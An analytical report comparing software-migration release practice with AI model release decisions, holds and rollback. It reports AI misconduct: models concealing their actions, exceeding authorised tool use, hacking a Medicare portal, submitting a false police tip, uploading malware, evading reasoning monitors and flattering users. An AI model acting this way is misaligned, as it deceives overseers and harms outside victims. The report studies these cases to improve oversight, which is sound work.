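Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks and found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. The median score for governance was 20%, although a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. These gaps are the easiest to close, because banks and airlines already know how to appoint a risk officer and no new research is needed.

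Outsiders mostly see the result of a release decision. Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards, on or around the day of release, and can revise them later. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The correction was useful, but it came after the go decision. Readers don't see a decision log, so they can't tell whether the advisory group was unanimous or what else the company considered.

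### Outside deciders

Since June 2026 the US government has also had a role. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order creating a process to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is formally voluntary. GPT-5.6 was the first release affected. OpenAI limited it to about 20 customers approved by the administration later in June, while the government was still designing the process.

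Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls, a separate power, to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A developer deciding whether to volunteer could hardly ignore that example. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

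Critics objected to both the procedure and the evidence. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. Stamos also works for an AI security company, and the government may have had evidence he hadn't seen.

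The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The critics' complaint over GPT-5.6, that the criteria were unpublished, therefore still applied. The government is at least independent of the developer's sales targets, but it has political interests of its own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further from 2028, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

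Publication and audits leave the release decision with the developer. An annual audit may come months after a release, too late to stop it. But an auditor could find out whether the person named to make the decision received the safety group's advice, and a company that expects this check has a reason to keep a proper record.

### TSB's migration in April 2018

TSB had once been part of Lloyds Banking Group and still ran on Lloyds' systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move it to Proteo4UK, a version of its own banking platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build and run the platform. TSB had to transfer live services and data to systems run by someone else, as companies do when they move to a public cloud like AWS.

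TSB had planned to finish the move in November 2017, but it fell behind and that September postponed it to early 2018. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, commissioned by TSB's board and published in 2019, criticised the bank for planning "right to left", which means choosing the end date first and fitting the work in before it. The board should have asked why a delay of about four months was enough when some parts of the programme were as much as seven months late. The new plan also had more of the testing run in parallel.

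TSB moved some functions early and tried the platform with its own staff, but it moved most customers and their data in a single migration over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. A fault that appeared only under full load would therefore reach almost every customer at once.

The board gave its approval after executives reported that the bank was ready. Slaughter and May found that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready. Engineers had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres, on the wrong assumption that the two were set up identically. SABIS had confirmed its readiness in writing, but it relied on dozens of suppliers, and some of their assurances described work they only expected to finish. When a supplier says it will be ready by Friday, someone needs to check on Friday that it is before the gate can be passed.

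TSB moved the data successfully, but the services built on it failed. Customers couldn't get into their accounts online or by phone, branches had trouble serving them, and some people saw other customers' details. TSB brought in IBM, which reported in a preliminary assessment a week after the cutover that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live. IBM had been there only a few days, but later investigations also found serious gaps in the evidence of readiness.

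In their final notices of December 2022, the UK's two financial regulators said that TSB didn't return to normal until December 2018. The bank received 225,492 complaints in about a year and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million after a 30% discount for settling. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised SABIS properly.

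The fines were small compared with TSB's other losses. The bank put the cost of the failed migration at £330.2 million for 2018, and about 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year.

TSB had more independent oversight than most AI developers do. The bank had its own risk staff and a board legally separate from SABIS, and two regulators supervised it. The regulators faulted the bank for not assessing thoroughly enough whether SABIS could do the job. The board could have refused to go ahead, but much of what it knew about SABIS's readiness came from SABIS.

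### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the ratings probably reinforced that preference.

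The model passed its automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users, as in a canary release, and they seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly, and the model's flattery may have improved its score.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release criteria included no test for sycophancy, so the testers' concern wasn't backed by measurements, as the good results were. The company considered holding the update on the testers' word alone but decided to go ahead. It later called this "the wrong call".

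OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In migration terms, OpenAI allowed a tester's negative judgement to count as a failed criterion.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Seventeen months later, OpenAI faced an objection backed by better measurements. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave the reason that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

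The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. In tests it hid the truth about actions it had or hadn't taken. It also used outside tools and services without asking permission, in ways that went beyond its task, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports from an interview Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

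These failings are worse together. A user can restore a wrongly deleted folder if the agent reports the deletion, but if the agent claims to have deleted nothing, the user may find out much later or not at all. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI's decision on Astra 6.1 was a hold or a stop. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) treated it as a cancellation. OpenAI stopped this version but planned to use its base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The decision also didn't cover every 6.1 model. Four weeks later, the company published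 an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series.

The timing gave OpenAI reasons both to release the model and to hold it back. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Gangwar notes that the company could have announced the model there. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within its authority would have been very hard to defend that week.

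Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Beaumont's report doesn't say who made the decision, or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

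### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the no-go. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model became available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day, along with a smaller model called Sol. Customers on several paid plans got access immediately.

The evidence that OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's faults is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of long tasks. If those tests cover the behaviour that held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI had reversed most of the decline.

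Honest reporting had not fully recovered. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their descriptions of their work. For example, a model might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that it never got the payment system to connect. OpenAI's Blocker Deception test is named in both the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and an October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the company was checking for something of this kind within days of the no-go, and possibly before it.

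Other findings make the good results harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also declined, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become more misleading as models improve.

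OpenAI also added safeguards, which it described as its strongest yet, and said it had tightened internal security against misuse and against unauthorised behaviour by the models. It needed these measures because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, as well as its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

These headline findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much the newer model improved on GPT-6.1 or which training changes were responsible. They also don't explain why doing worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting was a reason to stop in September but acceptable in November. Readers have to infer a plausible reason, such as that omitting an obstacle is less serious than lying about one's actions, or that the later decline may have been smaller or come without the tendency to exceed instructions.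 If OpenAI had published its limit for each test in September, readers could have checked whether the November scores met it.

### Why one decision went the other way

People had reason for doubt before each of the three decisions. TSB's programme was late and its supplier's assurances were incomplete. OpenAI's testers disliked the GPT-4o update. In September 2026 OpenAI's researchers again raised concerns, but they also had evaluations of the behaviour that worried them, with an older model for comparison. It is harder for decision-makers to overrule a test that the company chose for this purpose than to dismiss a feeling that something is off.

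The burden of proof may have differed too. TSB's board accepted forecasts as evidence of readiness, and OpenAI in 2025 treated the absence of a bad score as a reason to proceed. With GPT-6.1 Astra, worse results than before on two tests were enough to stop, even though the model was better at other things. That rule resembles a migration team's requirement that the new system be no slower than the old one, but it applies to honesty and obedience.

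OpenAI had less to lose from a delay than TSB did. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a strong model to sell, whereas TSB had already announced one delay and still depended on Lloyds' systems. But this doesn't fully explain the difference between the two decisions, because OpenAI also had little to lose by holding the GPT-4o update, since the previous version was working, and it went ahead anyway. Having little to lose makes it easier to hold a release, but it doesn't help if nobody has defined what would justify holding it.

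Three cases can't prove much, particularly when two are famous because they went wrong and the third because it was so unusual. TSB's mistake led to 225,492 complaints, but nobody can see what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model would have behaved tolerably in public, OpenAI gave up some sales for little benefit. The no-go was still a sound decision on the evidence OpenAI described, and a release manager should judge it on that basis.

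### Can a developer be its own gate?

Jackson thinks OpenAI's no-go decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was right but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one deciding. Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such a judgement. Companies can make money by having the best model on the market, and a rival may take advantage of any delay. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its own agents, and it waited weeks to tell Australian officials that one had accessed government medical data. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the no-go but wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions.

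A developer can operate a gate, in the sense of a point where set criteria can stop the next wave. OpenAI, for example, stopped a model that it had planned to sell within weeks. Jackson finds little support for the suspicion that this was a publicity stunt, noting that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

OpenAI hasn't shown that it would still stop a release under more commercial pressure. If GPT-6 Astra had been a year old and Anthropic had just released a much better model, OpenAI might have treated the same two bad scores as problems to fix after launch. Nobody outside the company has seen the criterion, so outsiders might not notice if OpenAI relaxed it. It is hard to tell, for example, whether the model released in November met the original standard or a lower one.

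Handing the decision to someone else doesn't automatically solve this. TSB's board was separate from the company that built the platform, but it relied on that company's account of its own work. An outside decider who receives only the developer's summary is in much the same position. DORA found no sign that outside approval reduced failures, and the US government's vetting has no published criteria.

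Independent evidence therefore matters at least as much as an independent decider. A developer could publish its limits before testing and let an outside evaluator run the relevant tests, with enough access to run them properly and the right to publish the results without the company's approval. It could also arrange that only the chief executive can say go, but either the head of safety or the board's safety committee can say hold. This is because a mistaken hold loses the company some weeks of sales, while a mistaken go may harm people who never used the product and have no say in the decision.

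This would still fall short of the regulator Jackson wants, one that can refuse a release. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield also argues for enforceable rules led by governments. The case for such rules is good where the possible harm is severe and falls on outsiders, because the developer's board does not answer to them. A regulator would need technical staff and published criteria to do better than the arrangement of June 2026. Until one exists, many releases will pass only through the developer's own gate.

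### Whether staff can object

The people most likely to notice a problem work for the developer, so a gate also depends on whether they feel able to raise it. OpenAI's researchers appeared to have won an argument on September 28, and on October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside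 evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, especially about a model that can break into other people's systems, and a researcher can violate a reasonable rule for a good reason. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach by a salesperson the same way.

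The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an evaluator may tell the next evaluator less. A release manager can reduce that risk by writing down, before testing starts, what staff may share with outside evaluators and whom to ask when they aren't sure. The go/no-go record should also list any objections and name who answered each one.

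## Watching each wave and choosing how long to wait

After a go decision, the release manager has to choose what to watch and when to start the next wave. Migration teams usually need to wait a few days. For AI models, the few incidents with a public timeline suggest that some harms take months to find, longer than the 13 days that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each took to reach the public.

### From cutover to handover

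In the hypercare process that AWS describes, the application owner first checks that the migration worked and tells the migration team. For the next one to four days, the owner reports any problems directly to that team. The migration team then goes through a handoff checklist with the cloud operations team, which takes over and emails the owners that hypercare has ended. After that, owners report problems to the service desk.

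The hypercare period is short partly because AWS expects the migration work on a wave to take three or four weeks, and a month of hypercare would leave the team supporting old waves while it prepared new ones.

When the hypothetical wholesaler moves order entry and invoicing in wave 5, its engineers watch error rates, the time it takes to save an order, the queue of orders from the web shop and the nightly backup. They also compare the number and value of invoices with a normal day's, and read the reports to the support desk. Server monitoring won't detect the wrong tax on an invoice, but a customer will probably complain about it.

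A few days are enough to reveal most faults because a business repeats most of its work every week. On Monday morning everyone logs in at once and puts the new system under its first full load. The system runs the invoices that night, and by Friday the staff have done nearly all their routine tasks in the cloud at least once.

Month-end processing is the usual exception. If the wholesaler goes live on the 19th, hypercare ends by the 23rd, but the accounts don't close until the 31st. The job that closes them might still try to connect to the database at its old address, and nobody would know until it failed. Quarterly tax returns and the annual stocktake happen even less often. The wholesaler could run the month-end job early on a test copy, using last month's data, or book a migration engineer for the 31st. Either would cost less than extending hypercare for the whole wave to watch one job.

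### Hold times in software deployment

Cloud providers constantly update their own services and wait hours or days between stages, a pause they call bake time. Graphite, a software company, quotes Amazon's rules for a typical update. AWS starts each wave with "one box", which can be a single server. Engineers wait at least an hour after that stage, at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later one. The longest wait comes when the update first reaches a whole region's customers, and later regions mostly repeat that test.

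Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* also calls for waits of hours and days rather than minutes, so that people in different regions and jobs have time to use the service normally. For one Azure product, Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* tells customers to expect at least 24 hours between phases. According to Zhang, a program manager at Microsoft, the purpose is to find most of the faults that testing missed, and to find them while the update is still small in scale.

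Amazon's teams can require a minimum number of events as well as a minimum time before the wait ends, such as at least 100 requests to a particular function. Without such a rule, 12 hours with no problems would count as evidence about a function nobody had used. A hundred requests with no failures show that the new code has run, but they don't prove much about rare failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 3%.

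Emergencies can justify a shorter wait. Microsoft gives the example of a security breach and advises companies to decide beforehand who may approve the shortcut and under what conditions. Teams should still run the skipped tests as soon as they can, in parallel with the release.

### Two changes that skipped the stages

Hold times protect customers only from changes that are released in stages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update without staging it, and the update crashed its customers' Windows computers.

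CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon, its product that runs on customers' machines and looks for attacks. New versions of the program went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files with instructions for spotting new kinds of attack had no such stages, because they were meant to allow a quick response.

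The fault began in a version of CrowdStrike's Falcon program released in February 2024. It introduced a type of file with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The tests accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing one. Four files released in March and April worked for the same reason. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required the missing value, and computers crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

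Google Cloud had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by the ticketing company Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On May 29, Google had added code to the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Engineers released the code region by region, but it ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Two weeks later somebody made such a change, and the new policy data, which contained blank fields, reached every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so the checking system crashed repeatedly around the world.

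Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes, though one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

At both companies, the faulty code had gone through a staged rollout and then did no harm for weeks or months. A longer wait wouldn't have exposed it, because the data that triggered it didn't exist yet. A requirement like Amazon's, that the new code actually run before the wait ends, would have had a better chance of exposing it. CrowdStrike has since added stages and bake time for its detection files, and Google promised to spread such data gradually, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. According to del Amo Casado's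 *Advancing safe deployment practices*, Microsoft's Azure already had a policy of staging configuration changes as well as code.

### Changing a model after its gate

After a model passes the gate, AI developers can also change the product without changing the model's weights, the part they tested most carefully. A hosted model comes with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation), tools such as a web browser, and safeguards such as misuse classifiers. The developer can edit any of these in minutes, for all users at once.

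In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI reported that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process for such changes.

Later changes can also make a model more capable, which has no real parallel in a migration. A model's abilities depend partly on its prompts and tools, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and on its token budget. Suppose a developer tests a model as an agent that works for an hour at a time, releases it, and three months later lets it work for a day. The agent may then be able to do things that the gate was supposed to rule out. API customers can also make the model more capable by attaching their own tools.

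The release plan should list the changes that require a new go/no-go decision, such as a new tool that can alter outside systems, a much larger budget, a looser classifier or weaker account checks. Each of these changes requires repeating the relevant dangerous-capability or safeguard tests. Small edits to the wording of a system prompt can go through an ordinary canary release.

It is harder to choose a waiting time for urgent fixes to safeguards. A developer who sees a jailbreak spreading has the same reason to hurry that CrowdStrike had, and a 24-hour wait would give attackers another day. But a bad fix could lock out every hospital using the model, or switch off the classifier it was meant to improve. Running the fix on 1% of traffic for a few minutes first would catch most mistakes that serious. A trial like this would probably have caught CrowdStrike's mistake too, since the computers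 crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a notification of the relevant kind.

### How late harms have come to light

The Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about OpenAI's breach of a government website in June 2026, so the public timeline is unusually full. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

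The following month, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip through the site's form as an invented witness, as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

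| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Days to detect | Days to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 | 9 |

Most of the delay was in detection. Both companies found the incident only when they went back through old records. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts in July, starting with those on cybersecurity and leaving "lower-risk" tests like the random web pages until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That order was sensible, but it delayed the discovery of the tip.

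A 13-day hold would have ended before either company knew anything was wrong, and even a 54-day hold would have been too short to catch the police tip. The comparison isn't exact, because both incidents happened in the developers' own work and not in a wave of customers. In some ways that should have made them easier to find, since each company had complete records and no customer's privacy to protect. But a customer watching an agent fill in a police form might have objected immediately.

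Two cases are also too few to set a standard. Known cases probably understate the delay too, because an incident from June that takes a year to find won't appear in a list made that December.

However, the length of these delays doesn't depend only on the harm. Both companies already had the evidence and could have found the harm sooner by reading that evidence earlier, though doing so takes a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet although its instructions described a simulation with no connection. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code.

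A release manager can shorten the wait by making review a condition for ending it. The next wave would start only when monitors had screened all the agent activity from the current one and people had checked a random sample, including work that looked low-risk. Like Amazon's rule about a minimum number of requests, this condition depends on the evidence collected and not just the time passed. It doesn't help with misuse that looks like ordinary work in the logs. In those cases, the developer may depend on police or security firms to trace an attack back to the model.

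Teams releasing a model can also borrow the handoff checklist used in migrations. Before moving on to the next wave, a team can list the open jailbreak reports, unexplained alerts and unread logs, and name a person responsible for each, so that monitoring continues after the hold ends.

### Telling the people affected

A developer that finds an incident late did not have evidence it needed at its own go/no-go gate. If it delays disclosure, the victims and outsiders judging the next release go without that evidence for even longer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, three weeks after its security team documented the Medicare breach and a week before it told Australia. Meanwhile, the weakness in the portal stayed open to anyone else who might find it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

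Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. A company needs time to confirm what happened before it contacts the police about a murder case. But according to the police, Anthropic shut down the test the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to act internally. It could have sent the police a short warning that day and the details later.

Sometimes the public learns of an incident only from reporters. Nolan (2026) describes in Fortune how a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks, so better monitoring wouldn't have helped in this case.

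Even a prompt warning can go unread for hours and take days to reach senior officials. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Migration teams avoid this with a contact list in the runbook. An AI developer can't list every possible victim, but it can agree on a contact with each national cybersecurity agency before a release.

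California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers. California also requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Of the two cases in the table, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's general deadline but missed New York's, and OpenAI's 29 days would have missed both. The shorter deadline forces a company to report before it fully understands an incident, so New York should expect more false alarms and corrections. That tradeoff seems reasonable when the same fault may still be active elsewhere.

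Neither deadline would have sped up detection, because both start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that reads its logs slowly has longer before it must report anything. The laws also may not have covered these cases. California's definition is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which doesn't easily fit a false tip in a spam folder or a breach with no known access to patient records. The reports also go to the state, so a victim in another country could still wait for months.

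### What waiting is worth

While developers wait, people who would benefit from a model go without it. Two economics papers examine when waiting is still worthwhile.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms whose effects on outsiders are uncertain. A developer can learn about those effects through a beta test, which releases the algorithm to a small group before a full release. The paper finds that neither mandatory tests nor a regulator's approval is enough, because a developer who doesn't pay for harm to others still has a reason to build something too risky in the first place. If testing is cheap, mandatory tests combined with liability for harm come close to the best outcome for society, even when the developer can't pay for all the damage.

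Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that an economy should adopt a potentially dangerous technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster, much as AWS advises for migration waves. Society learns about the danger over time, and some users may be unable to stop using the technology after a disaster, so it is better to keep their number small until more is known. Faster progress can even be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because the danger then also grows faster. The model also suggests that one rule for every sector is generally not enough, which supports dividing a release by function.

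In both papers, the case for caution depends on learning about the risks before the technology is everywhere. Beta testing has to reveal the harm to outsiders, and a small wave of vetted partners reveals little about misuse. Gradual adoption has to leave time to discover the danger, but if people learn mainly by using the technology, slower adoption also slows the learning. Neither model can determine how long to hold a particular release.

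A simpler calculation shows what a release manager would need to know. Another week of waiting is worthwhile if:

p × H > B

Here p is the chance that the extra week reveals a problem in time to prevent serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, and B is the benefit lost by waiting a week. Suppose the benefit of a full release is $50 million a week. If p is 1%, waiting is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than $5 billion. If the harm would cost $200 billion, which is in the range OpenAI calls severe, a 1 in 4,000 chance is enough to justify waiting.

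On those figures almost any wait looks justified, but the calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of p. If nobody is reading the logs, or the harm takes six months to surface, p for the next week is close to zero and waiting achieves little. Money spent on faster detection can therefore be worth more than extra weeks of waiting. The benefit, B, also includes safety benefits, such as the repairs defenders could have made with the model. And the company estimates p and H itself, although most of the harm would fall on other people.

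### When a rival is close behind

A developer might object that waiting is pointless if a competitor will soon release an equally capable model, or publish one with open weights, because attackers would get the ability anyway and the developer who waited would have lost customers.

The objection has some merit when it comes to misuse. Once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, holding back a hosted one protects few people from misuse. But the harm the objection assumes has not happened yet. If rivals need 6 to 12 months to catch up, as Anthropic estimated in June, waiting a few weeks still keeps the ability away from most attackers for those weeks. A rival may also withhold the most dangerous functions from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

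Defenders can use the time for repairs. Some of the critical flaws that Mythos found in internet infrastructure had gone unnoticed for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

But repairs are slow. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first six and a half weeks, open-source maintainers would need more than ten months to patch the serious flaws that Anthropic had already reported to them, which could use up the whole head start. The true pace was probably faster, but a delay still helps much less if the developer only waits. Paying maintainers, or sending engineers to write patches, would get more flaws fixed in the same time.

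The objection doesn't apply to harm from the developer's own agents, even when a rival is a week behind. A competitor's release doesn't affect whether OpenAI's agents break into a health portal, and a developer that discovers such behaviour during a small wave can correct it before millions of people use the model.

Developers also have an incentive to believe that a rival is close. A release manager can apply OpenAI's rule for relaxing safeguards to hold times, and shorten a hold only when a rival's release is confirmed, not when one is rumoured. If the rival releases first, the manager can shorten the part of the hold meant to give defenders a head start, and keep the part needed to finish reading the logs.

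## Rolling back a release

If a team finds a serious fault during a wave, it must either repair the new version or return to the old one. Migration teams plan the rollback before they start. AI developers can take a hosted model offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but people may already have used it to do things that nobody can reverse.

### A weekend cutover that fails

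Many migration plans treat rollback as "a lone slide at the end of the deck", according to AWS's *Migration Rollback Strategies*. AWS advises teams to write the rollback steps in as much detail as the migration steps, and to hold a practice run in the 30 days before the move. The old system also has to stay intact, so engineers shut down the old servers at the cutover but delete nothing. They dismantle the servers only after the business has tested the new system and its performance has held up.

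The team decides beforehand what will trigger a rollback. AWS recommends rolling back immediately if a critical fault affects the whole system and nobody knows how long the repair will take. If the fault is confined to one part and the repair should take less than two hours, the team tries the repair first. It fixes minor faults in the new system without rolling back. The team also sets a time limit for diagnosis, and rolls back if it still can't explain the problem and how to solve it when the time runs out. AWS considers the exact limit less important than having one.

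The hypothetical wholesaler has set 8 pm on Sunday as the latest time to turn back, so that order entry works again by 6 am on Monday. The weekend might go like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 8 pm | Stop order entry and the applications that share its database. Hold new web shop orders in their queue. |
| 8:30 pm | Copy the last changes to the cloud database and compare the number and value of orders. |
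| 11 pm | Shut down the old servers, start the applications in the cloud and redirect users to them. |
| Sunday, 9 am | Staff test the new system. |
| 2 pm | Release the queue, so that live orders reach the cloud. |
| 6 pm | Staff notice that invoices leave out the tax. Engineers get two hours to find the cause. |
| 8 pm | The cause is still unknown, and the head of sales orders the rollback. Engineers stop the cloud applications and hold the queue again. |
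| 8:30 pm | Point the network addresses back to the old data centre and restart the old servers. |
| 9:30 pm | Copy the 60 orders taken since 2 pm into the old database and compare the totals. |
| Monday, 1 am | Start the old applications and test them. |
| 3 am | Release the queue to the old system, three hours before staff need it. |

The step at 9:30 pm is easy to forget. AWS's rollback template marks it "if required", and it is required whenever anyone has used the new system. If the engineers only switched the old database back on, they would lose six hours of orders, including those of the 60 customers who have already received confirmations. The wholesaler had set its limit for lost data at 15 minutes. To avoid rushing this step, engineers can copy every change back to the old database from the moment the cloud system goes live.

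Going back to the old system gets harder every day after launch. At 500 orders a day, the wholesaler would have 2,500 new orders to move back by the Friday after a launch, along with the resulting stock movements and invoices. It reaches the point of no return when it wipes the old servers, when it stops copying changes back and the two databases drift too far apart, or when returning would cost more than repairing the new system. AWS has teams schedule in advance when to stop the copying and when to dismantle the old servers. The wholesaler should schedule both for after its first month-end.

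### When the old version can't read the new data

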